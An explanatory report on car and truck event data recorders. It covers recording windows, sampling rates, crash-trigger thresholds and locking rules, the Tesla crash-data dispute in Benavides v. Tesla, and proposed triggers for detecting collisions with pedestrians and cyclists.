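The researchers first took EDR records from a national crash database and checked whether each one included the moment when the driver began to brake, steer or release the accelerator. If the steering wheel was already turned in the reading from 5 seconds before the crash, they counted the start of the steering as missed. NHTSA reports that the EDR missed the start of the driver's action in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of road departures.

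These percentages are uncertain. SAE International, an engineering standards body, pointed out that few of the cars had recorded any steering data. Some older EDRs measured the steering wheel's angle only in steps of 16 degrees, so smaller movements didn't register and the researchers may have missed some early steering. They may also have counted ordinary steering as an attempt to avoid a crash, because drivers turn the wheel to follow a bend too. The records show that drivers were often already steering 5 seconds before the crash, but not always that they were trying to avoid it.

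Records that stop at 5 seconds can't show how many seconds would be enough, so the researchers turned to two naturalistic driving studies, in which instruments recorded people's everyday driving over millions of trips. The researchers timed whole manoeuvres, with these results in seconds:

| Type of event | What the researchers timed | Half took no longer than | 90% took no longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
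| Rear-end | time to the closest approach | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| Intersection | approach and crossing | 12.6 to 15.1 | 16.0 to 18.6 |
| Road departure | drifting out of the lane until recovery | 3.2 | 6.0 |

The ranges for intersections run from two-lane to seven-lane crossings. The largest value in the last column is 18.6 seconds, which a 20-second record covers. Without intersections, 12.3 seconds would have met the same 90% standard. A 5-second record would hold more than half of the rear-end and road-departure events, but hardly any complete trips through an intersection.

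The study's two results for road departures are hard to reconcile. In the crash records, the EDR missed the start of steering in 88% of cases, yet in everyday driving 90% of drifts out of a lane were over within 6 seconds. This may be partly because the everyday drivers recovered, while the drivers in the crash records did not. Counting every turned wheel as evasive steering may also have inflated the 88%. Either way, the case for a 20-second window rests mainly on intersections, where an investigator wants to know whether the driver slowed for a stop sign or ran a red light.

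Manufacturers doubted that investigators needed such a long record. General Motors had already extended its record to 8 seconds, which it considered more than sufficient after working with police and crash reconstruction specialists. SAE argued that the extra seconds would nearly always show steady driving, and that the researchers had timed drivers' behaviour rather than the causes of crashes. It also objected that the cars studied lacked modern safety features such as automatic braking, which might have prevented some crashes.

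NHTSA replied that driver behaviour usually causes crashes, and cited research in which driver error contributed to 93% of the crashes observed. It also noted that the anti-lock brakes on some newer cars in the driving studies had come on between 2 and 9 seconds before a crash. By the study's numbers, 8 seconds would cover 90% of road departures and more than half of rear-end events, but few intersection events. Whether GM is right therefore depends largely on how much an investigator gains from seeing the approach to an intersection.

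### Memory and backup power

NHTSA also raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10. At 100 km/h a car travels about 14 metres between readings at the old rate and less than 3 metres at the new one. A driver can press and release the brake within half a second, so an EDR that takes two readings a second may miss the braking. Investigators could still have misread a longer recording made at the old rate.

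Counting the reading at each end, the number of readings per signal is

old record: 5 × 2 + 1 = 11

new record: 20 × 10 + 1 = 201.

This is about 18 times as many readings, but the memory needed grows much less. The change affects seven signals, of which only speed, accelerator or throttle position, and braking are compulsory. An EDR that saves all seven at one byte per reading needs 7 × 190 = 1,330 more bytes per crash. A typical complete record would therefore grow from 929 bytes to 2,259, or 2.43 times its former size.

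GM expected its records to grow 11.5 times, from about 720 bytes to 8,260. The estimate was this high because GM's EDR saves 46 pre-crash signals, and the company preferred to record them all at the same rate to keep its software simple. NHTSA answered that manufacturers could leave signals outside the requirement unchanged, and that some EDRs already record different signals at different rates. It also said that many newer EDRs had enough memory as they were.

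Backup power is a separate constraint, because the capacitors have to last until the EDR has saved the whole record. The energy for this is roughly

energy needed = power drawn × time to write the record.

If the EDR writes at the same speed and draws the same power, saving a record 2.43 times as large takes 2.43 times as much energy. The capacitors that supply this energy also have to fire the airbags and, in an electric car, help shut off the high voltage, so a designer can't simply divert energy from those jobs to save a longer record.

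A recorder needs backup power as well as memory. A Ford built in 2007 could record more than 20 seconds before a crash, but it did so in the computer that controlled the engine and transmission, which had no backup power, so the record didn't meet NHTSA's requirements for surviving a crash. Ford later moved the function to the controller for the airbags and seat belts, which saves only 5 seconds but has the backup power to do so.

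NHTSA thought the problem was cheap to solve. It found that a capacitor with about three times the capacity cost two cents more and could be almost the same size. The Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association (MEMA), which represents suppliers, argued in its comments on the later proposal to delay the rule that larger or additional capacitors could change the circuit board, housing and mounting space, and might even require new crash tests. Even so, NHTSA's estimate of the total cost is small, at $0.87 per car for new software alone and up to $2.20 with new hardware. The suppliers had a stronger argument about time, because they finish the software for a new car about 18 months before production starts.

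SAE warned that testing a 20-second record at crash speed would require a test track more than 985 feet long, which no crash laboratory had. NHTSA pointed out that the car can idle in place for most of the 20 seconds and then accelerate.

### The delay until 2031

The 2024 rule would have applied to most cars built from September 2027. Fiat Chrysler, SAE and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' association, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. In May 2026 NHTSA kept the 20-second window and the rate of ten readings a second but gave manufacturers more time. A quarter of each company's EDR-equipped cars must comply in the production year that starts in September 2028, half the next year and three quarters the year after. All must comply from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers and for vehicles built in stages or altered.

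The manufacturers had an unusually strong bargaining position because American rules don't require them to fit an EDR. A company that can't meet the new requirements in time can comply by disabling the recorder. In 2024 NHTSA wrote that it did not share the concern that companies would do this. By 2026 the Alliance had told the agency that manufacturers could disable the function where a redesign wasn't feasible, and NHTSA gave that risk as one of its reasons for the delay. Losing every record from a car model would be worse for investigators than having 5-second records for a few more years.

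Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that over 99% of new cars already had EDRs and that the change required little more than software and a small amount of memory. It also pointed out that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set for the rule. A vehicle technology group within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers agreed that the change needed little memory and asked NHTSA to keep the 2027 date.

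NHTSA estimates that the delay saves the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million before discounting. It has no estimate of what investigators lose, because it could not work out how many lives better crash records save. The low cost per car supports the safety groups' view that the hardware is not a serious obstacle. But a car designed around an older airbag controller may need changes that are cheap in a new model but difficult to make in the middle of a production run.

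### What each window assumes

A program detects a car crash almost at once, so NHTSA only had to consider how long the causes of a crash take to unfold. It chose a window that covers about nine cases in ten, assuming that the actions worth knowing about begin within 20 seconds of the impact. The record therefore misses the start of slower causes, such as a driver fighting sleep for an hour or brakes wearing out over months.

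ICAO and EASA assumed that investigators need at most one whole flight, and made the window long enough for the longest flight rather than for only nine out of ten. Airlines know how long their flights last, so this part of the window's length is reliable. The time until somebody acts is much less certain. EASA allowed an hour for it in 2013, and the 25-hour window leaves about seven hours after an 18-hour flight, minus any time taken up by the crew's preparations and delays. Neither allowance is a measurement of how long people take to report an event.

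EASA had better evidence for another time limit in the same proposals, the battery life of the beacon that helps searchers find a recorder under water. In several accidents the signal had faded before searchers could locate it, and EASA raised the minimum from 30 days to 90. The closest evidence on late reports is the NTSB's list of lost recordings, which leaves out those that people saved in time. To choose a CVR window as NHTSA chose the one for cars, a regulator would need the reporting delay for every serious event, including those whose recordings survived. Without those figures, 25 hours is well founded as an allowance for long flights, but regulators can only guess whether it is enough for late reports.

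## How does a car's recorder decide that a crash has happened?

An event data recorder (EDR) detects a crash when the car's speed changes by a large amount in a very short time, or when an airbag or similar restraint fires. The American requirements are in Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which NHTSA wrote in 2006 and revised in 2008 and 2011. NHTSA's later work on the 20-second window did not change the trigger or the locking rules. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles of model year 2021 had an EDR that complied with Part 563, so almost every new American car uses the same minimum definition of a crash.

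### From the sensors to the trigger

Accelerometers in the airbag controller measure how sharply the car is speeding up or slowing down. The EDR uses their readings to calculate delta-V, the change in the car's velocity over a stated short time. It multiplies each reading by the time since the previous one and adds up the results. The EDR gets data on speed, accelerator position and braking from other parts of the car.

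All these readings go into the EDR's temporary buffer, which the tools that investigators use to download EDR data can't read.

Federal regulations in force in June 2026, as reproduced by the website CustomsMobile, define an event as a crash or similar occurrence that either reaches the trigger threshold or deploys a non-reversible restraint, whichever happens first. The threshold is a change in velocity along the length of the car that "equals or exceeds 8 km/h within a 150 ms interval". If the EDR also records sideways delta-V, a sideways change of 8 km/h in the same interval also meets the threshold.

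A non-reversible restraint, such as an airbag, works only once. Many seat-belt pretensioners, which pull the slack out of a belt, are also non-reversible. Including these restraints in the definition matters most for side impacts, because an EDR that measures only lengthwise delta-V could otherwise miss a crash that fires the side airbags.

The EDR tests the two directions separately. An angled impact that changes the car's speed by 7 km/h lengthwise and 7 km/h sideways has a combined delta-V of about 9.9 km/h, but it doesn't reach the threshold in either direction, so it counts as an event only if a restraint fires.

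### Why hard braking doesn't fire the trigger

One g is the acceleration of a falling object, 9.81 metres per second squared. To find the average acceleration at the threshold, convert 8 km/h to metres per second and divide by the time:

8 ÷ 3.6 = 2.22 m/s

2.22 ÷ 0.15 = 14.8 m/s², or about 1.5 g.

Each g of average acceleration changes the car's speed by about 5.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The table applies this to four cases.

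| What happens to the car | Change of speed within 150 ms | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking at 0.9 g | 4.8 km/h | no |
| A jolt of 10 g that lasts 5 ms | 1.8 km/h | no |
| An impact averaging 1.5 g | 8.0 km/h | yes, just |
| An impact averaging 2 g | 10.6 km/h | yes |

A driver can't brake hard enough to reach the threshold because the tyres would lose their grip first. On a dry road, ordinary tyres can slow a car at roughly 1 g at most. An emergency stop from 100 km/h at 0.9 g takes about 3.1 seconds, and the car loses no more than 4.8 km/h in any 150 milliseconds of it. A collision can slow the car much faster because the force comes from the object it hits.

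The 150-millisecond limit matters as much as the 8 km/h threshold, because without it the trigger would fire whenever a driver stopped at a red light. A trigger based only on peak acceleration could fire when the car hit a stone or a sharp bump, which can produce a high reading for a few milliseconds without slowing the car much. Measuring delta-V over that interval excludes most of these jolts as well as gradual changes in speed.

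The threshold doesn't perfectly separate crashes from ordinary driving. Braking at 0.9 g takes 4.8 km/h off a car's speed during the interval, so a pothole that takes off another 3.2 km/h in that time would fire the trigger. Some real collisions also fall below the 8 km/h threshold.

### Time zero

The trigger fires partway through a crash, but investigators need to know when the crash began. The EDR therefore measures time from an earlier moment, which the regulation calls time zero.

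In some cars, a jolt starts the program that controls the airbags, and the recorder treats that moment as time zero, the start of the crash. In others, the program runs all the time, and time zero is the start of the first 20-millisecond period in which the car's lengthwise speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h, an average of about 1.1 g. Braking at 0.9 g stays below this threshold because it changes the speed by only 0.64 km/h in that time. For a sideways impact, the threshold is 0.8 km/h in 5 milliseconds, or about 4.5 g. If a non-reversible restraint, such as an airbag, deploys first, time zero is the moment it deploys.

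Hitting a pothole may well pass the 0.8 km/h test without the car's delta-V reaching 8 km/h. The EDR then has no event to save, so time zero is provisional until the trigger fires.

The next table lists the steps for a hypothetical car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and slows at a steady 10 g. Real crashes are less regular, but the order of the steps is similar.

| Time after contact | What happens |
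|---|---|
| 0 ms | The bumper touches the wall, at about time zero |
| 2 ms | The car has lost 0.8 km/h, enough for the EDR to mark time zero |
| 23 ms | The car has lost 8 km/h and the trigger fires, unless a restraint has fired it already |
| 142 ms | The car has stopped |
| about 160 ms | The event ends, because the car's speed has changed by no more than 0.8 km/h in the last 20 ms |
| about 190 ms | The EDR may stop recording delta-V, 30 ms after the end of the event |
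| afterwards | The EDR finishes writing the record to permanent memory, on capacitor power if the battery has failed |

### What enters the record

Part 563 requires 15 items in every record. Some, such as speed, accelerator position and braking, describe the approach to the crash. Others, such as whether the driver's seat belt was fastened, are single readings from one second before the crash. The crash calls for much more frequent readings, so the EDR records delta-V every 10 milliseconds for up to a quarter of a second. It also records how long after time zero the controller ordered the front airbags to deploy.

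Part 563 sets much looser timing limits for data from the approach than for data from the crash. It allows the reading labelled "one second before" to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before time zero and time zero. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 30 metres in that time. If the brake reading changes from off to on at that point in the record, an investigator can't be sure whether the driver braked a full second before the impact or only at the impact.

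Part 563 requires the record to survive crash tests that cars already have to pass. Afterwards, its last entry must show that the EDR finished writing the file, and investigators must be able to retrieve the record for at least 10 days. In 2004 NHTSA had proposed 30 days, without external power. The accelerator, engine speed and brake readings are among those an investigator wants most, but they are exempt from this requirement, probably because nobody works the pedals in a crash laboratory.

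The EDR's dependence on the airbag sensors also limits its accuracy. Manufacturers told NHTSA that deceleration in a crash test can briefly exceed 50 g, more than some sensors can measure. Sensors with a wider range respond less precisely to small changes and could make the airbags work less well. To protect airbag performance, NHTSA's 2011 revision applies the accuracy requirements only within the sensor's range and requires the record to show when a reading first exceeded it.

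### Which records does the EDR lock?

Part 563 gives the most protection to records of crashes in which an airbag deploys. The table shows what can happen to each kind of record when a later event occurs.

| Event | Must the EDR lock the record? | Can a later event without an airbag deployment overwrite it? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontal airbag deploys | yes | no |
| A side or curtain airbag deploys, and the EDR records sideways delta-V | yes | no |
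| A side or curtain airbag deploys, and the EDR doesn't record sideways delta-V | no | no |
| Only another restraint fires, such as a pretensioner | no | yes, if the manufacturer chooses |
| No restraint fires, but delta-V reaches the threshold | no | yes, if the manufacturer chooses |

The EDR must be able to save up to two events whose records aren't locked. Suppose a car with two empty slots hits a kerb hard enough to fire the trigger on Monday, has a minor collision on Wednesday, and has another collision on Friday in which no airbag deploys. Manufacturers may choose whether the EDR replaces one of the earlier records with Friday's collision or keeps both and saves nothing on Friday. If a frontal airbag deploys on Saturday, the EDR must in either case save that crash and lock its record, replacing one of the unlocked records.

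Two slots also let an EDR record a crash with more than one impact, as when a car hits another vehicle and then a tree. Part 563 treats two events as one multi-event crash if they begin within five seconds of each other, and the EDR records the gap between them to a tenth of a second. An association of foreign car manufacturers warned NHTSA that the EDR can record the second impact only if the first leaves the EDR's power supply and sensors intact.

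### How NHTSA arrived at these rules

In 2006 NHTSA wanted comparable records from every manufacturer without making EDRs so expensive that companies stopped fitting them. It estimated that 64% of new light vehicles had an EDR and believed many existing designs could meet the rule with modest changes. A trigger based on delta-V suited this aim because the recorder could use measurements already available in the airbag controller. Investigators and ambulance services can also use delta-V to judge how severe a crash was. NHTSA hoped EDR data would support systems that call for help automatically after a crash.

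A much lower threshold would have been closer to the smallest change in acceleration those sensors can detect. Manufacturers gave NHTSA the example of a 100 g sensor whose readings fit in a single byte, so it reports acceleration in steps of about 0.39 g. Hard braking is just over two steps, and the trigger threshold is about four. Averaging many readings helps, but a sensor built for crashes still measures ordinary driving rather coarsely.

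Memory was also scarce, so the 2006 rule ranked events by importance. When an airbag deployed, the EDR had to delete the data from any previous crash, then save and lock the new record. When the trigger fired without an airbag deployment, the EDR had to clear its memory before saving up to two new events.

The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers pointed out that these instructions contradicted each other. The EDR was supposed to lock the record of an airbag deployment but also delete all earlier records at the next minor event. The Alliance added that deletion took processing time and destroyed useful data even when another slot was empty.

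NHTSA largely accepted these arguments in 2008. It agreed that an EDR still deleting old data might fail to record a second airbag deployment soon after the first. The revised rule lets the EDR overwrite old data without a separate deletion step, and use an empty slot first if there is one. NHTSA kept the lock on airbag records to discourage tampering. The lock makes it harder for an owner to erase the evidence of a crash by causing a new event that overwrites it.

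In the same round of comments, the Automotive Occupant Restraints Council, a trade group, worried that several insignificant jolts from potholes might together change a car's speed by more than 8 km/h and produce a record of a crash that never happened. This is physically plausible, because a car at 100 km/h travels 4.2 metres in 150 milliseconds. That is more than the distance between its front and rear wheels, so both axles can hit the same pothole within one interval.

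The Council asked NHTSA to count the change in speed only from the most recent time zero if that was less than 150 milliseconds earlier. The current definition doesn't include the Council's proposal. NHTSA answered that allowing EDRs to overwrite records would deal with insignificant ones. That works only in EDRs whose manufacturers chose to overwrite old records.

The 2011 revision widened the trigger. Under the earlier rule, which still appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an event required either a velocity change of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag deployment. The Council had asked NHTSA to confirm that manufacturers could choose to treat the firing of other restraints as a trigger. NHTSA instead added every non-reversible restraint to the definition, so a crash now counts as an event if a seat-belt pretensioner fires, even if the velocity change stays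 below the threshold.

The revision also narrowed the locking requirement. According to a later NHTSA summary, an EDR must lock the record of a side-airbag deployment only if the EDR also captures sideways delta-V. Without that measurement, the record lacks the best indication of how severe the side impact was, so it is probably less worth keeping permanently in a small memory.

### Benavides v. Tesla

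A record can go missing even after the trigger has worked and the car has saved the data. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside his parked truck.

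The car saved a file, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot, showing what its cameras had detected before the crash. Electrek (2025), a trade site hostile to Tesla that drew on the trial transcript, reports that the file also contained EDR data and readings from the car's internal network. The file's name included the words "airbag deployment", which suggests that the deployment triggered the save. The snapshot was separate from the EDR's own record. Part 563 excludes sound and video from EDR data, so the regulation's locking rule didn't protect the camera footage.

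Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article based on court documents and interviews, that the car uploaded the file to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash and a server sent back an automatic confirmation. Moments later the car "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. According to court testimony, this is standard practice for Teslas. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also described such uploads as normal for a Tesla after a crash, though he had no direct knowledge of this case.

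Unlinking a file generally removes the computer's reference to it but leaves the contents in memory until the computer reuses the space. New data could therefore overwrite the local copy, as it overwrites the oldest sound in a cockpit voice recorder.

The copy on Tesla's servers seemed to be gone too. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Thadani and Siddiqui don't explain how both accounts can be true.

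About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and its screen unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. The company acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching the computer on could have started automatic processes, such as a software update, that might have overwritten the snapshot.

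The snapshot survived, and the Florida Highway Patrol kept the computer. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computer back and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years studying damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly, and the two sides eventually agreed he could work on the data himself. In October 2024, five and a half years after the crash, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory. Within minutes he found crash data that the car had marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

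The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. An EDR record could have shown McGee's speed and whether he braked in those seconds, but not what the cameras had detected. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the same data proved an attentive driver would have had time to react.

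Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla hadn't thought it had the snapshot, and that it would never have hidden evidence that helped its case. The plaintiffs' lawyers remained convinced that the company had acted deliberately. Judge Beth Bloom didn't find "sufficient evidence" of intent, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data.

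In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. The dispute over the data may have influenced the jury, although Tesla called it an "irrelevant issue" in its motion for a new trial. Tesla also argued that carmakers don't insure the world against reckless drivers (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in the federal appeals court.

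Whatever Tesla intended, the car's design left the only readily accessible copy with a company that the victims might sue. Automatic upload protects data well against fire and damage to the car, but deleting the local copy afterwards removes the backup. The plaintiffs recovered the local copy because the police had kept the computer and almost nobody had switched it on. That may not work again. The Washington Post reports greentheonly as saying that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract the file from a car that crashed today.

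## Which events does a crash trigger miss, and what else can start a recording?

A car's event data recorder (EDR) can miss a fatal collision if the person who dies was outside the car. Suppose an 1,800 kg car strikes a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two move off together. The collision conserves momentum (mass times velocity), so their common speed afterwards is

1,800 × 50 ÷ (1,800 + 75) = 48 km/h.

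Hitting the pedestrian slows the car by only 2 km/h, a quarter of the change the American trigger requires, even though the impact accelerates the pedestrian by 48 km/h in a fraction of a second and may well kill them.

For anything stationary that moves off with the vehicle,

speed lost = impact speed × struck mass ÷ (vehicle mass + struck mass).

The table applies this to other collisions and gives the impact speed at which the vehicle would lose 8 km/h. It ignores braking.

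| Vehicle | What it strikes | Speed lost at 50 km/h | Impact speed needed to lose 8 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 kg car | pedestrian, 75 kg | 2.0 km/h | 200 km/h |
| 1,800 kg car | cyclist and bicycle, 90 kg | 2.4 km/h | 168 km/h |
| 1,800 kg car | motorcyclist and motorcycle, 275 kg | 6.6 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 1,800 kg car | parked car, 1,800 kg | 25 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 40,000 kg truck | parked car, 1,800 kg | 2.2 km/h | 186 km/h |

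The trigger measures the force on the vehicle, which is a fairly good proxy for harm to the people inside, because a crash that sharply changes the car's velocity also sharply changes theirs. It is a poor proxy for harm to anyone much lighter than the vehicle that hits them, because the collision can seriously injure them while barely slowing the vehicle.

### Tests and real collisions

Michael Weyde, a German expert in crash reconstruction, describes a case that fits this calculation in *Need for a biofidelic dummy to determine triggers for Event Data Recording* (2025). A Volkswagen Touran hit and killed a pedestrian at 100 km/h. The car's American-type EDR saved nothing, but a separate accident recorder in the car recorded a speed change of only about 6 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Part of that change was probably due to the brakes, because the driver had begun to brake about a quarter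 of a second before the impact.

Weyde also analyses a test in which an Opel Corsa ran into the back of a stationary Volkswagen Tiguan at 15 km/h. The Corsa's speed changed by 14.5 km/h within 150 milliseconds, enough for an EDR to save a record. An EDR could therefore save a full record of a minor collision in a traffic jam but miss a fatal one at motorway speed.

In another test, a car hit a dummy at 52.6 km/h. Over the next quarter of a second, the dummy gained 45 km/h and the car lost about 5 km/h. Weyde reports that a car hitting an 80 kg dummy never changed speed by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and that in real collisions with pedestrians and cyclists the change is rarely more than 6 km/h.

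This evidence comes from tests and selected cases, so it can't be used to estimate the percentage of pedestrian collisions that leave no record. Judging from the physics, cars whose only trigger is the 8 km/h threshold probably miss a high percentage of pedestrian collisions, and nearly as high a percentage of collisions with cyclists. Motorcycles are heavy enough that some collisions with them reach the threshold. Some manufacturers, apparently including Toyota, set their triggers lower than the regulation requires, so a few of their cars may record collisions that other cars would miss.

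### Looking for a sharper jolt

Weyde proposes a trigger based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Deceleration builds up fairly gradually in hard braking. If it reaches 0.9 g over a fifth of a second, the average jerk is about 44 m/s³. In a test at 32 km/h, the impact with a dummy produced a jerk of more than 1,000 m/s³, although the car's delta-V stayed far below 8 km/h.

Weyde and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute compared new crash tests with ordinary driving in Berlin and with 9,535 records from crash recorders in official vehicles, some of which were not of crashes. Impacts with pedestrians stood out when the jerk exceeded 500 m/s³ within 4 milliseconds and 1,200 m/s³ within 10 milliseconds, especially in several directions at once. The researchers could clearly recognise these collisions from peaks in acceleration at speeds above about 15 km/h.

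A jerk of 500 m/s³ over 4 milliseconds changes the acceleration by only 2 m/s², or about 0.2 g. That is smaller than the 0.39 g steps in which a coarse airbag sensor measures. Weyde argues that cars with electronic stability control already measure acceleration finely and often enough to detect such a change.

The researchers also tested a simpler trigger, a delta-V of 0.5 km/h within 10 milliseconds. This is an average of about 1.4 g, close to the 1.5 g behind the present threshold, but the acceleration has to last only a fifteenth as long. The short time limit means that jolts from the road can also set off the trigger. A 5-millisecond jolt of 10 g changes the speed by 1.8 km/h, which is too little for the present trigger but more than three times the threshold of the simpler one.

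The choice is therefore between a trigger that misses collisions with pedestrians and one that records potholes. Weyde gives no rate of false triggers for either method, concedes that jerk won't reveal every impact, and says both need more testing. A pressure sensor behind the bumper cover may detect low-speed impacts better, because it responds to contact rather than to the motion of the whole car. In one test, such a sensor clearly registered an impact with a dummy at 10 km/h, but few cars have one.

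### Pedestrian protection as a trigger

Some cars have a bonnet that springs up when the car detects that it has hit a pedestrian, to leave more space between the person's head and the hard parts of the engine. The same detection can trigger the EDR to start a recording.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that the European Union and many other countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) includes the 8 km/h thresholds and the firing of restraints such as airbags, and adds a trigger for any "vulnerable road user secondary safety system". Such a system is outside the passenger compartment and deploys to reduce injuries to people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The event data recorder (EDR) must also lock the record.

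In another of Weyde's cases, a car severely injured a pedestrian, but its speed changed by only 5 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The EDR saved the data because the car had a pop-up bonnet.

The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to fit such a system, so the trigger does nothing in a car without one. The trigger also depends on a threshold designed for raising the bonnet, which manufacturers have good reason to set high because a bonnet that pops up by mistake inconveniences the driver and probably needs a repair. An unnecessary recording does much less harm, so a recorder that starts only when the bonnet pops up may miss doubtful cases worth saving.

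UNECE also asks for room for at least three events, while the American rule asks for two. When the memory is full, the EDR replaces the oldest unlocked record, unless the manufacturer has told the authorities of a different strategy. The record of a pedestrian collision in which the bonnet deployed must always take precedence over unlocked records, but the same collision may produce no record if the bonnet doesn't deploy.

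### Hard braking and last stops in heavy vehicles

A 40-tonne truck that strikes a pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 0.1 km/h. Even with a sensitive impact trigger, that change would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a rough road, so recorders for heavy vehicles need triggers based on what the driver or the truck does around the time of a collision.

The controllers of some American truck engines already recorded hard braking and the vehicle's last stop. TRL (2022), a British transport research company, consulted the industry and found little experience elsewhere with triggers for heavy vehicles. It noted that an American engineering standard, SAE J2728, recommends combining several triggers, including activation of anti-lock brakes, automatic emergency braking or stability control. TRL thought safety systems might be particularly useful for detecting collisions with pedestrians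 and cyclists.

UN Regulation 169, which covers trucks and buses, takes a similar approach. It entered into force in June 2024, according to the United Nations (2023) treaty record. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2220* (2024) has applied it in the EU since 7 January 2026. CSS Electronics' *EDR*, a guide by a company that sells data loggers, describes three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What fires it | What it can miss |
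|---|---|---|
| Sudden deceleration | slowing by at least 3.25 m/s² for at least 0.7 seconds | a collision in which the driver doesn't brake hard |
| Last stop | standing still for 20 seconds after driving faster than 24 km/h for at least 6 seconds, or standing still with the parking brake on or the master switch off | a collision long before the truck stops |
| Safety system | an airbag or belt pretensioner, anti-lock brakes, emergency braking or stability control | a collision to which none of these systems reacts |

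The truck's deceleration trigger requires a loss of speed of 3.25 m/s² × 0.7 s = 2.3 m/s, or about 8.2 km/h. A car's trigger requires almost the same loss, but the truck has nearly five times as long to slow down. Its average deceleration need only be 0.33 g, which a driver can easily reach by braking firmly for a traffic light.

The last-stop trigger creates a record when the vehicle stops, even without a jolt or hard braking, so it captures a truck that turns across a cyclist and then pulls up. Germany's *Statement on EDR provisions for heavy-duty vehicles* (2023) supported the trigger for this reason. German statistics showed that a significant share of collisions between heavy vehicles and vulnerable road users happened below 50 km/h, and Germany wanted to understand them better. The United States answered that the draft needed more technical work. According to *UN R HD-EDR* on GlobalAutoRegs,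 a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the United States later complained that others had ignored its repeated warnings about technical deficiencies in the trigger.

According to CSS Electronics, records under the regulation can run from 20 seconds before an event to 10 seconds after it. If a driver doesn't notice a collision and stops a minute later, the record of that stop won't include the collision.

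Another weakness of the last-stop trigger is that a truck stops many times a day. The recorder needs room for at least five events, but it is required to lock only those in which an airbag or other restraint fired. A stop after a collision with a cyclist would usually leave an unlocked record. If the manufacturer has the recorder replace the oldest unlocked record, a driver who doesn't know about the collision could erase it with five more stops, perhaps within hours. Frequent saving also wears out the memory. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 169* lists a January 2025 proposal to adjust the last-stop trigger because of this wear.

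Manufacturers are still unhappy with all three triggers. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations for carmakers and their suppliers, call them unreliable signs of a crash. The paper responds to new UN rules for automated driving that base reporting thresholds on EDR triggers. The associations object that the deceleration trigger is too sensitive for storing detailed data over several months, and would prefer to rely on airbags and other restraints or on a new independent trigger.

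Their objection is stronger for reporting than for recording, because an unnecessary report takes up a manufacturer's and a regulator's time, while an unnecessary record uses only a little memory. A trigger that is too unreliable for counting crashes can therefore still be worth using to save data. But if the triggers for trucks depended mainly on airbags, recorders would again miss most of the collisions with pedestrians and cyclists for which Germany wanted the last-stop trigger.

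CSS Electronics proposes avoiding triggers in the vehicle. Its logger can record continuously in a loop that holds, for example, the last six months of data, and software searches the data for events after somebody downloads it. A badly chosen threshold would then not lose an event, because investigators could search again with a better one. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, and the loop would still overwrite any data that nobody downloaded within six months.

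### Abrupt actions and emergency braking

Toyota's Vehicle Control History, a recording function separate from its EDR, saves data when the driver or the car does something abrupt, such as braking hard or activating the stability control. It can therefore record near misses, which investigators may find as useful as collisions. It is not triggered when a driver never sees a pedestrian and continues at a steady speed, unless one of the car's own systems intervenes.

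UN negotiators are considering triggers of this kind for cars in general. UNECE's *UN R160*, a set of amendments its vehicle safety experts discussed in April 2026, covers emergency braking, rollovers and collisions with vulnerable road users. A related draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs has separate labels for emergency braking in response to a pedestrian, a bicycle or a motor vehicle. The EDR would also record the estimated time to collision, from 0 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. For driver distraction warnings, the record would reach back 240 seconds, twelve times as far as the new American window.

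An emergency-braking trigger would work even if the braking prevented the collision, but only if the car detected the danger. If the cameras and radar miss a pedestrian, the car doesn't brake and this trigger doesn't start a recording, although investigators would particularly want to know why the sensors failed. Adding a jerk trigger would help, because an impact can produce a jolt even if the sensors detected nothing.

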